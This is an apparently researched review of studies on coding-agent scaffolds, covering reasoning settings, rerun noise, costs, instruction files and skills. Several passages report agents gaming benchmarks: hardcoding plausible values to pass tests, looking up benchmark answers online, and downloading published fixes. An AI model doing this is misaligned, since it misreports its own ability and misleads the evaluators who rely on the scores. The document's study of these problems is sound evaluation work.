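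The paper doesn't test an explanation for the losses, and it's hard to tell what the reasoning setting changed. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and OpenAI does not disclose what its levels mean. A higher setting didn't always make the agent write more. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 0.55 million tokens without reasoning and 0.16 million with it. Its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 13.1%, and its cost from $56 to $16. The agent may have given up or answered sooner with reasoning on, in which case extra work wouldn't explain the drop in accuracy.

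### What the logs showed

The researchers also used a language model to flag particular kinds of behaviour in the agents' logs, and checked samples of the flags by hand. In those samples, 87% to 100% were correct.

Some of the lost points came from the scaffold. AssistantBench's instructions are to return an empty answer if the agent can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models followed the scaffold and explained why they were abstaining, which the evaluator graded as a wrong answer. AssistantBench's instruction not to guess also led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold answers when it had found the right information. This doesn't explain the losses from reasoning, because Opus did better on AssistantBench at the higher reasoning setting.

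Agents also gained some points without solving the task. Some wrote plausible values directly into their programs to pass the tests of SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, or to answer questions in CORE-Bench, where the task is to reproduce a paper's results by running its code. In eight cases, an agent on AssistantBench found the benchmark's answers online, though it did not always use them. The researchers also found from the logs that a scaffold in τ-bench's official code contained examples taken from the test itself. They discarded all their runs with that scaffold, which had cost about $1,000.

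After controlling for the model, benchmark and task, the odds of success were 1.87 times as high when an agent verified a result, for example by writing a test or consulting a second source. This correlation may not be causal, since an agent that is already close to a solution has more to verify. But it fits the evidence that checks work better when they bring in new information than when the model only rereads its answer.

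### Do simple baselines work only on easy tasks?

HumanEval favours retrying because the programs are short, an attempt costs about a cent and the examples quickly show whether it has failed. Many long tasks lack all of these advantages. If a task takes 100 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, an attempt succeeds only 0.6% of the time unless the agent can recover from errors. Starting again would be wasteful, and a scaffold that saves progress or catches mistakes early could be far more useful. Kapoor and colleagues accept that reflection and debugging may help on harder programming tasks. They also note that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason, outperformed GPT-4o with retries and reflection, even after accounting for the computing used.

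A larger scaffold doesn't always help on hard tasks, however. On SciCode, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared a single direct attempt with an agent that could run Python and search Wikipedia. Across nine model configurations, the direct attempt did better in four, worse in three and equally well in two. In total, the direct attempts solved 22 problems for $29, and the agents with tools solved 19 for $804. Every configuration solved fewer than 10% of the problems, so the small difference in accuracy means little, but the difference in cost is large.

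The choice of scaffold mattered much more on repository tasks. On a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Agent, which has its own interface for editing code, beat the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons. With o4-mini at low effort, SWE-Agent scored 54% and the general-purpose scaffold scored 6%. The general-purpose scaffold was also complex. It made a plan every four steps and offered web search, a browser, a file editor and a second model for reading images, so these results don't show that complex scaffolds beat simple ones. SWE-Agent's tools suited the job better, and minimal scaffolds have also done well on such tasks.

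Results from later models strengthen the case that a good scaffold can matter. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard website reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench with a scaffold built on Claude Code than with the earlier one, and the group now considers the benchmark solved. Part of the improvement came from correcting grading errors by hand, so the evaluator changed along with the scaffold.

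Newer evidence on reasoning effort is still mixed. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tested 23 agents on software specification design, and even the best scored below 50%. Agents that cost more generally scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but higher reasoning effort did not improve every model. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort got 61% of the top score for 10% of the cost. The correlation covers different models as well as different settings, so it doesn't show that raising any one model's effort would help.

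The objection is therefore right about retrying as a method, but complex agents still need a baseline. On a long task, the baseline can be a model running in a plain loop with a command line instead of a model giving a single answer.

### How to run the comparison

For a new coding scaffold, the Princeton results suggest running at least these alternatives under the same evaluator:

- the model alone, with one attempt;
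- the same model with retries, with and without a rising temperature, using whatever tests the complex agent can see;
- a cheap model that hands over to a stronger one after a failure;
- the new scaffold with its main addition removed.

The last comparison isolates the addition, while the retries show how much of its gain comes from having more attempts.

A comparison should give each agent the same budget, in money or tokens, or report accuracy across a range of budgets. Warming already matched the best version of LDB with well under half of LDB's budget. When there is no test to stop the loop, a simple agent can use its budget to generate several answers and take a majority vote. Kapoor and colleagues recommend controlling for cost even when studying only an agent's design, because otherwise gains from extra attempts can be mistaken for gains from a better design. They also recommend publishing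 token counts with the dollar cost, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

The tasks used for the final score should be new to the developers as well as to the model. STeP, once the top agent on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, scored 35.8% using fixed procedures written for that benchmark's tasks. One procedure reached a user's profile by adding a set ending to the web address, and it would fail if the site changed its address format. A developer who wants an agent to keep working after such changes should reserve altered websites for the final test, and one who wants a general web agent should reserve whole kinds of task. Of the 33 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, eight had or planned a suitable held-out set, and 17 had none and no stated plan to add one.

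## Elaborate and minimal coding scaffolds on the same tests

A model in a plain loop with a command line can be a serious coding agent as well as a baseline. mini-SWE-agent is little more than that, yet its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems with a thousand times as much code, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. Those scores come from different models and dates, so they can't show how much the extra code helps. Liu and Han tested this by running the same models in mini-SWE-agent and in two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. Pass rates differed between scaffolds about as much as between two runs of the same scaffold, while costs sometimes differed several-fold. Freehand, a scaffold released in December 2026, has since outscored the scaffolds made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by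 leaving more decisions to the model, but only with strong models.

### What the larger scaffolds add

mini-SWE-agent puts the task in a first message, and the model replies with one shell command. The scaffold runs the command, adds it and its output to the conversation, and calls the model again. This is the loop that *You don't need long context* (2026) describes. When the model has finished, it submits a patch, a file that lists its changes to the code. It needs no separate tools for reading or editing files, because the shell can do both. *Harness Engineering* counts about 100 lines of code for all this: a loop, one prompt template, one tool, a list of messages and two limits.

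Larger systems add safety checks, error recovery, cost management and support for extensions. Many users need these, but an agent scored by tests on its final patch gets no credit for asking permission before deleting a file. Larger systems also add fixed instructions, more tools, and rules for shortening the conversation (compaction), all of which can change the patch. The table lists the main differences in Liu and Han's set-up.

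| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions sent with every step | 800 tokens | 7,000 tokens | 16,600 tokens |
| Tools | Shell | Shell, and tools to read, edit, write and search files | Shell, and tools to read, edit and write files |
| When the conversation grows long | No compaction; the attempt ends when the context is full | Compacts at about 78,000 tokens | Compacts at about 78,000 tokens with the Qwen models, 168,000 with GLM-5.3-Flash |
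| When one response reaches its length limit | Never happened with Qwen3.8-27B | Does not tell the model to continue | Tells the model to continue |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is similar in size. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*, reports that it has about 15,100 tokens of fixed instructions and 23 tools. alokrm (2026), in *FreeHand Agent Harness*, says Codex summarises the conversation when the context is 90% full. Faisal puts Claude Code's fixed text at 8,500 tokens, about half of what Liu and Han measured, perhaps because the release or the counting method was different.

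### The rerun as a yardstick

Liu and Han ran seven models in all three scaffolds, from the small open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Claude Opus 5.5. They split SWE-bench Verified into 45 hard tasks, which annotators had expected to take a programmer more than an hour, and 447 others. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the larger set. They also reran every model at least once without changing anything.

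The agents had no internet access. In earlier runs that allowed it, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Of those 312 attempts, 96% passed, compared with 71% of attempts that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these results because agents that downloaded the fix got credit for work they hadn't done.

Two runs can have the same pass rate and still pass different tasks. Suppose that out of n tasks, b pass only in run A and c pass only in run B. Then

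share of tasks that flip = (b + c) / n,

difference in pass rate = (b − c) / n.

Rerunning the same setup on the 45 hard tasks flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, or about six tasks. If four of those six flip from fail to pass and two from pass to fail, the pass rates of the two runs differ by 4.4 points even though the setup is the same. Swapping the scaffold also flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, while swapping the model flipped 26%.

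These flips also set a limit on what a comparison can detect. If two scaffolds are equally good, each flipped task is as likely to favour one as the other, so the chance that all six favour the same scaffold is

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%,

just under the usual 5% threshold. With five flips it would be 6.3%. A gap of six tasks out of 45, which is 13 points, is therefore barely significant even in the cleanest case, and Liu and Han calculate that they would detect a true difference of that size only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time. Many published gains from new scaffolds are smaller than 13 points and come from a few dozen tasks.

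### Small differences on average, with exceptions

The first table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each combination passed, with rerun results after a comma. Two runs lost one or two tasks to infrastructure faults.

| Model, hard tasks | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 | 19, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
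| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

The second gives pass rates on the larger set. For Claude Opus 5.5 it covers the 391 tasks that all three scaffolds completed.

| Model, larger set | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
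| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

Claude Code sends the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent sends the least. Averaged over the four models on the larger set, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). mini-SWE-agent was ahead by 1 or 2 points with the two Qwen models and behind by about 2 with the two stronger models. This pattern may be chance, because the test for disagreement between models fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

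The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how a single run can mislead. In its first run on the larger set, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference even after correcting for the number of comparisons. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Liu and Han also tested this model on spreadsheet editing and data analysis. On spreadsheet editing, they could rule out any difference above 2 points. On data analysis, Claude Code had the highest pass rate in one run and the lowest in the next.

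OpenCode was the exception. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent (90% interval 7 to 23). Testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. Liu and Han found a likely cause for part of the lower score with Qwen, but did not find one for the higher score with DeepSeek.

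### How a scaffold can lose a task the model could solve

The likely cause was OpenCode's cap on the length of a single response. OpenCode cut responses off at 32,000 tokens, sometimes mid-reasoning, and did not prompt the model to continue. In the run with Qwen3.8-27B, 34 attempts ended this way, typically after 11 steps. All but one failed, and 32 made no changes to the code. Claude Code reached its cap in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended there.

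The 33 failures are 7.4% of the tasks, almost as much as the whole gap, but some of those attempts would have failed anyway. Liu and Han therefore repeated 73 affected tasks with a cap of 131,000 tokens, and passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts (p = 0.076). The increase is six or seven tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the larger set. Leaving out every task on which either scaffold hit a limit shrinks the gap against Claude Code by more, from 7.9 to 3.4 points, but also removes tasks that may have been hard for other reasons. On either estimate, the cap explains only part of the gap.

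They also gave OpenCode the prompt to continue that Claude Code uses, and re-tested 41 tasks whose first attempt had failed with a cut-off response or with the code untouched. The pass rate was 63.4% with the prompt and 58.5% without it, a difference well within chance. The unmodified scaffold therefore passed more than half of the tasks it had previously failed. A developer who repairs a scaffold and re-tests only the failed tasks will usually see an improvement, even if the repair does nothing.

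Fixed timeouts can stop work that would have succeeded. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The harness that decides least wins*, wrote two small scaffolds and ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in both. One scaffold stopped every command after 20 seconds. On a software build that takes 35 seconds, the models passed one of four attempts in this scaffold and spent eight to ten turns trying to get around the limit. In the other scaffold, the models chose their own limit, passed all four attempts and needed three turns. The task was designed to hit the timeout, so the result shows that a fixed limit can cause failures but doesn't show how often it does.

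A time limit can also apply to the whole attempt, but reaching it doesn't prove that it caused the failure. In Liu and Han's experiment, 12 OpenCode attempts at the hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B ran out of time. With a limit about six times as long, none did, and passes rose from 31 to 32 out of 89.

*Compaction* replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary, which may leave out an error message or file name that the next step needs. In ComtradeBench, an agent lost points in a similar way when the record of a retry dropped out of its short context. But an agent that keeps the whole conversation can run out of context. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent did so on 11 of the 45 hard tasks, while the two scaffolds that compact each lost at most one task that way. Those two scaffolds passed only three of the 11 tasks between them, so the model would probably have failed most of them anyway.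 Passing all three would have raised mini-SWE-agent's score by 6.7 points.

*Fixed instructions* take up context space and add to the cost. Claude Code took 88 steps per hard task with GLM-5.3-Flash, and resending its instructions and tool descriptions at each step used about 1.5 million input tokens per task, compared with 66,000 for mini-SWE-agent. A single copy would fill an eighth of the Qwen models' 131,000-token context. Instructions can also require steps that the task does not need, such as a written plan before a one-line fix.

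*Extra tools* seem to matter less than their number suggests. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on the hard tasks in modified versions of Claude Code. It passed 35 or 36 in the ordinary version, 36 and 37 without the editing tools, and 34 without the shell. It also passed 34 in a release from a year earlier, at 44% of the cost. A badly configured environment can do more harm than a long list of tools. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compared five scaffolds with the model Kimi K3. Several scaffolds started SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment, so imports failed and the agents retried repeatedly. The amount of waste was not consistently related to the number of tools.

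Scaffolds with similar scores may fail in different ways. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. OpenHands-SDK tended to fail at verification or run out of turns, while OpenCode tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out. Each scaffold had the same typical failures with both models. The logs are therefore a better guide than the pass rate to what needs fixing.

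### Similar pass rates at different prices

The choice of scaffold affected cost more than success in Liu and Han's runs. The table shows the mean cost per attempt, with values from reruns after a comma.

| Model and tasks | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard (yuan) | 0.97, 1.06 | 0.56, 0.52 | 1.81, 2.09 |
| HY4-Preview, hard (yuan) | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.41, 1.63 | 2.86, 2.42 |
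| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set (yuan) | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard (dollars) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each success cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the scaffolds' costs were within 10% of each other.

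The smallest scaffold did not always use the fewest tokens. Each step sends the whole conversation so far to the model again, so extra steps can use more tokens than a short prompt saves. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per hard task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

This also affects comparisons at an equal budget, which the Princeton group had recommended. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three scaffolds passed about 83% of the larger set in the first run. Liu and Han then rescored the results, counting any attempt that wrote more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Under this rule, Claude Code passed 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. The agents did not know about the budget and might have used fewer tokens if they had.

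Accounting errors can also upset cost comparisons. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares vendors' scaffolds with a neutral one on private programming tasks. Its August version applied one scaffold's way of reporting reused input to all three. A later review found the mistake, and the revised version recalculates every cost from the raw records.

### Freehand and the decisions left to the model

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freehand* that prompts, tool sets, timeouts and compaction rules are all decisions someone fixed before the model saw the task. They call such rules a "crutch" for weaker models and a "cage" for the strongest.

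Freehand has a single shell tool and a prompt of about 200 words, which describes the environment without prescribing a way of working. The model sets the time limit for each command and can edit its own conversation history through the shell to choose what to keep. After every turn, a meter shows how full the context is and how many tokens, how much money and how much time the agent has used. Freehand is short, but it still has two features that mini-SWE-agent lacks, the meter and the editable history.

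The main test compared Freehand with Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, each running its own developer's model (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, respectively). It covered 11 combinations of model and benchmark, with tasks including terminal work, science and operating a desktop. Freehand scored higher in all 11, by 5.1 points on average, and cost 49% less. In a separate side-by-side rerun, the other scaffolds took 17% to 62% longer.

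Faisal reports that the widest margin was on OSWorld 2.1, a benchmark of desktop tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% in Freehand at $3.96 per task, and 68.3% in Codex at $14.94. Faisal also gives mean costs over all settings of $3.23 and $6.70, a saving of 52%, so the 49% may be an average of the savings in each setting.

Freehand also outscored a scaffold that had only a shell but kept a fixed workflow and fixed timeouts. Both had one tool, so the number of tools can't explain the gap. The two scaffolds differ in workflow, timeouts, editable history and the meter, and any of these could have contributed. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) notes the same limit in its comparison of five whole scaffolds, which can't attribute a difference to any one design decision.

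With lower-tier models the order reversed, and the vendors' scaffolds scored higher, by 5 to 7 points according to alokrm. This resembles the break-even rule for a checking step. Instructions that prevent many mistakes in a weak model prevent fewer in a strong one, but they still use up context and interfere with its work.

Alfred and Bob tried a small version of the experiment, with two attempts at each of eight tasks. One scaffold required the agent to explore, plan, implement and verify, and the other had a shell, optional notes and a meter. Excluding the slow build, every attempt passed with both scaffolds, but the second cost 13% to 17% less. The reversal did not appear. Haiku 5.5, the weaker model, did at least as well with less structure, perhaps because the tasks were too easy for it to need help.

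### Why Freehand's gains are larger

Chance is unlikely to explain all 11 wins. If the scaffolds were equally good and the settings were independent, Freehand would win all 11 only once in 2,048 times. The settings share models and benchmarks, so a chance sweep is more likely than that, but random variation would still have to favor Freehand in every setting. The result in any single setting is less certain, because rerunning the same scaffold on a modest number of tasks can produce a gap of about 5 points.

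Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the disagreement with Liu and Han. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40 cents per attempt on their hard tasks, while the average task in the Freehand study cost several dollars. Timeouts and poor summaries are more likely to cause problems on longer tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 also passed 93% to 95% of the larger SWE-bench set in every scaffold, which left almost no room for a 5-point gain. The 45 hard tasks left more room for improvement, but there were too few of them to detect a gain of that size.

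The choice of models also matters, because Claude Opus 5.5 is the only one in both main comparisons and most of Liu and Han's other models are cheaper and weaker. On the larger set, mini-SWE-agent was slightly ahead with the weaker models and slightly behind with the stronger ones, so their results don't support the claim that strong models do better with less scaffolding. But mini-SWE-agent is not a close substitute for Freehand. Its system prompt describes a workflow, and the model can't edit its history, so it is more like the shell-only scaffold that Freehand beat. Both findings could be right, with mini-SWE-agent roughly level with Claude Code and Freehand ahead of both on long tasks with strong models.

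Unlike Liu and Han, Zeng and colleagues tested a scaffold they had designed themselves. Designers can adjust their own scaffold whenever a benchmark exposes a weakness, while the vendors' products are tested unmodified and have to serve many kinds of users. Nothing indicates that Freehand owes its lead to such tuning, and its code is public. A test by other researchers on new tasks, with reruns, would be more informative than further results from its designers.

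Two other comparisons favour mini-SWE-agent. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models on 58 chains of coding tasks and compared mini-SWE-agent with Codex, OpenHands SDK and a small scaffold called pi. Five of the 12 differences clearly favoured mini-SWE-agent, and none clearly favoured another scaffold. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the other scaffolds were also more likely to break tests that had to keep passing. They did so in 36% to 62% of chains, compared with 26% for mini-SWE-agent. The 12 differences are not fully independent, because each model's three share one mini-SWE-agent run, and a lucky run would bias all three in mini-SWE-agent's favour.

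In *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna attempted 100 SWE-bench tasks twice in each of two scaffolds. It succeeded in 73.0% of attempts with mini-SWE-agent and 47.5% with SWE-agent, the scaffold with its own editing interface that did well in the Princeton evaluation. The outcome changed between attempts on 10 tasks with mini-SWE-agent and on 31 with SWE-agent. Rerun noise can therefore depend on the scaffold, and an estimate of it from one scaffold may be too low for another.

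### Capability does not settle which scaffold suits a model

If weaker models need more structure, they should lose more points than strong ones in a generic scaffold. The payments company Ramp ran coding models in their own scaffolds and in one with only a shell, and micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) lists the largest and smallest losses. The index is a general measure of the model's ability.

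| Model | Index | Own scaffold | Shell only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

The two strongest models lost little or nothing, which fits Freehand's account and the success of minimal scaffolds with the two frontier models in SWE-Serve. But Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index, and one lost 0.8 points while the other lost 9.8. The six models were also picked from the two ends of a list, which exaggerates any pattern.

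Training may account for some of these pairings. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on examples from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when run with another, while the base models varied far less. Even a capable model could therefore do worse with only a shell if it has learned to edit files with its developer's tool. The gap between scaffolds also depends on the set of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

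A model's settings can also change what it needs from a scaffold. When Liu and Han switched off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers, the model lost 11 points on the hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent. In Claude Code and OpenCode, its score rose by 2 to 3 points, which is within the noise. The larger scaffolds may have supplied some of the structure that the model's reasoning normally provides.

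### Where more scaffolding helps

Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with the full one. ClawBeat's *Fryday #8* (2026) identifies the scaffold as OpenClaw and the model as GLM 5.1. The 54-point rise is far larger than the noise, so the extra code clearly helped. But it may be weak evidence on whether an elaborate agent beats a simple one, because a poorly connected scaffold can fail whatever its design. Before blaming a scaffold's length or tools for a low score, a developer should check that the scaffold can reach the files and submit its patch.

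ClawEnvKit, another 2026 project, reported gains of up to 15.7 points from fuller scaffolds. ClawBeat also reports a comparison of ten scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 23.2% in the worst scaffold and 52.4% in the best. Comparing the best and worst of ten exaggerates the difference, because the scores of ten equally good scaffolds would typically span about three standard deviations from noise alone. Liu and Han cite standard deviations a little above 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which would make that span about 5 points, so most of the 29-point gap is probably real. But the ranking of scaffolds for one model was almost unrelated to the ranking for another (a rank correlation of −0.05), so this result, like OpenCode's, gives no reason to expect that one scaffold is best for every model.

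Scaffolding helps most when it provides something the model lacks. In one experiment that Liu and Han cite, a context-management package nearly doubled a small model's score when its context was limited to 20,000 tokens. A model with a large context would have had less to gain.

*Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) describes a test in which the programmer Naresh Jain had agents build the same web service ten times with a scaffold and ten times without. The scaffold supplied specifications of the service's interfaces, with worked examples of how it should handle failures, and a way to check the code against them. A separate set of 178 hidden tests determined the result. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all ten attempts under both conditions, but the scaffold raised its cost per attempt from $0.41 to $2.68. A cheaper model succeeded in three of ten attempts without the scaffold and all ten with it.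 The scaffold gave the cheaper model information about the service and rules for how to work, which the stronger model apparently didn't need.

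## Instruction files and skills added to coding agents

Developers can give an agent written guidance, like the specifications in Naresh Jain's test, without changing the scaffold's code. The usual forms are an AGENTS.md file, which describes one code repository, and a skill, which explains how to do one kind of task. AGENTS.md files have raised costs with no measurable change in the pass rate. Skills written by experts have raised the pass rate by about 17 percentage points on tasks chosen because they need such skills, but agents that wrote their own skills did worse than agents with none.

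### How the text reaches the model

An AGENTS.md file is a README for agents. It usually describes the code's layout, the build and test commands, and the project's style rules. The file for the shop's refund software might say that amounts are in cents and that agents should run every test before finishing. The scaffold puts the whole file into the context for every task, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake. Many coding agents also have a command that makes the model read the repository and write the file.

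A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a one-line description and then the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts or reference documents. The agent normally sees only the names and descriptions at first, and opens a skill if it seems to fit the task. The definition of a skill in *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the condition under which it applies, along with its instructions, its stopping rule and the interface for calling it.

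Both kinds of text come on top of the scaffold's own instructions and tool descriptions.

### AGENTS.md files barely changed the pass rate

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, tested four agents on two sets of Python tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, 300 tasks from well-known repositories that had no instruction files. The second was 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had added one. Each agent attempted each task once without a file and once with a file that a model had written using the agent's recommended command. It also attempted each new task once with the developers' file.

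| Agent | Lite, no file | Lite, model's file | New, no file | New, model's file | New, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the model-written files lowered the pass rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by 2 points on the new tasks (p = 0.37). The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). None of these changes is statistically significant. The developers' files beat the model-written ones by about 4 points (p = 0.038), but this difference would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons.

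The results in the current version of this study are too mixed to show that AGENTS.md files lower an agent's success rate, though people often cite it as evidence that they do. Scores were lower with model-written files in five of eight settings and higher in three, and developer-written files helped three of four agents. The data are equally consistent with a small benefit or a small harm.

Model-written files had a much clearer effect on cost, raising it by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. For Codex with GPT-5.2, the average cost of a new task rose from 38 to 57 cents. An evaluator that only ran tests would score the agent about the same with or without these files, but one that also deducted points for tokens would give it a lower score with them.

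### Agents follow instructions that the task does not need

The files affected what the agents did. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and less than once per hundred tasks when no file did. Agents with a file also ran more tests, and searched and read more of the repository. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens with a model-written file, and GPT-5.1 mini used 10% more.

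Gloaguen and colleagues removed one topic at a time from the model-written files and reran GPT-5.2 to see which instructions caused the extra cost. Removing the advice on testing cut the cost by 16% on SWE-bench Lite and 21% on the new tasks. The pass rate rose by 3.4 points on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 1.5 on the new tasks, but neither change was significant. Much of the additional testing therefore seems to have been unnecessary for passing the hidden tests. The experiment did not measure code style or security, so a developer who also cares about those might still want the additional testing.

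Agents with an instruction file took about as many steps to reach the first file that needed changing as agents without one. This was so even though nearly all the instruction files that Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 wrote contained an overview of the repository, which should help an agent find the right code. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with an instruction file, partly because it searched for the file and reread it, sometimes several times, when the text was already in its context.

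The overviews may have helped little because the repositories already contained the same information. To test this, the researchers had the models write their files as before, then deleted all other documentation before the agents started work. The model-written files then raised the pass rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The gain is small, and the test left out Claude Code to save money. But the files themselves had not changed, so their value seems to depend on what else the agent can read.

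### Skills written by experts and by the agent itself

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and engineering, and used fixed programs to check the results. In the current version, expert-written skills raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and scaffold from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

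The largest gains came where the skill supplied a specific method or data source. In one task, the agent must use river flow records to identify stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, agents improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with the skill, which gives the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose and instructions for fitting it.

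Such gains probably overstate how much skills help in ordinary use. The benchmark's rules required tasks to be much easier with skills, and its organisers chose skills from the best quarter of those they had rated. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, also object that some of the skills are close to being solutions. For one task about counting flood days, three skills supply the data service to call, the address of the flood thresholds and the code for detecting floods. Coding agents may also benefit less from skills than other agents, since in the benchmark's first version skills added 4.5 points in software engineering and 51.9 in healthcare.

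Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write useful skills for themselves. In the first session, an agent saw the task and a guide to writing skills, and had to write a skill without solving the task. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with that skill but without the first agent's reasoning.

| Skills provided | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI |
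|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Self-written | 34.9% (−8.1) | 35.5% (−11.3) | 24.5% (−11.5) |
| Expert-written | 61.2% (+18.2) | 66.5% (+19.7) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

The first version of *SkillsBench* reported an average loss of only 1.3 points. In that version, a single agent wrote a procedure and then solved the task in the same session, so it could not overlook its own notes. The current version uses two sessions, different models and some different tasks, so its larger loss doesn't show that models have become worse at writing skills.

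In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs whose logs the researchers examined, the solver never opened or mentioned the skill, so the skill's content probably didn't cause the loss in those runs. The share may be lower overall, because the researchers had picked runs with extreme results. Missing runs explain little of the loss. Between 3 and 8 of each agent's 261 attempts were missing, which would account for 1 to 3 points if all of them counted as failures. The results are good evidence that self-written skills didn't help in this set-up, but much weaker evidence that their content did harm.

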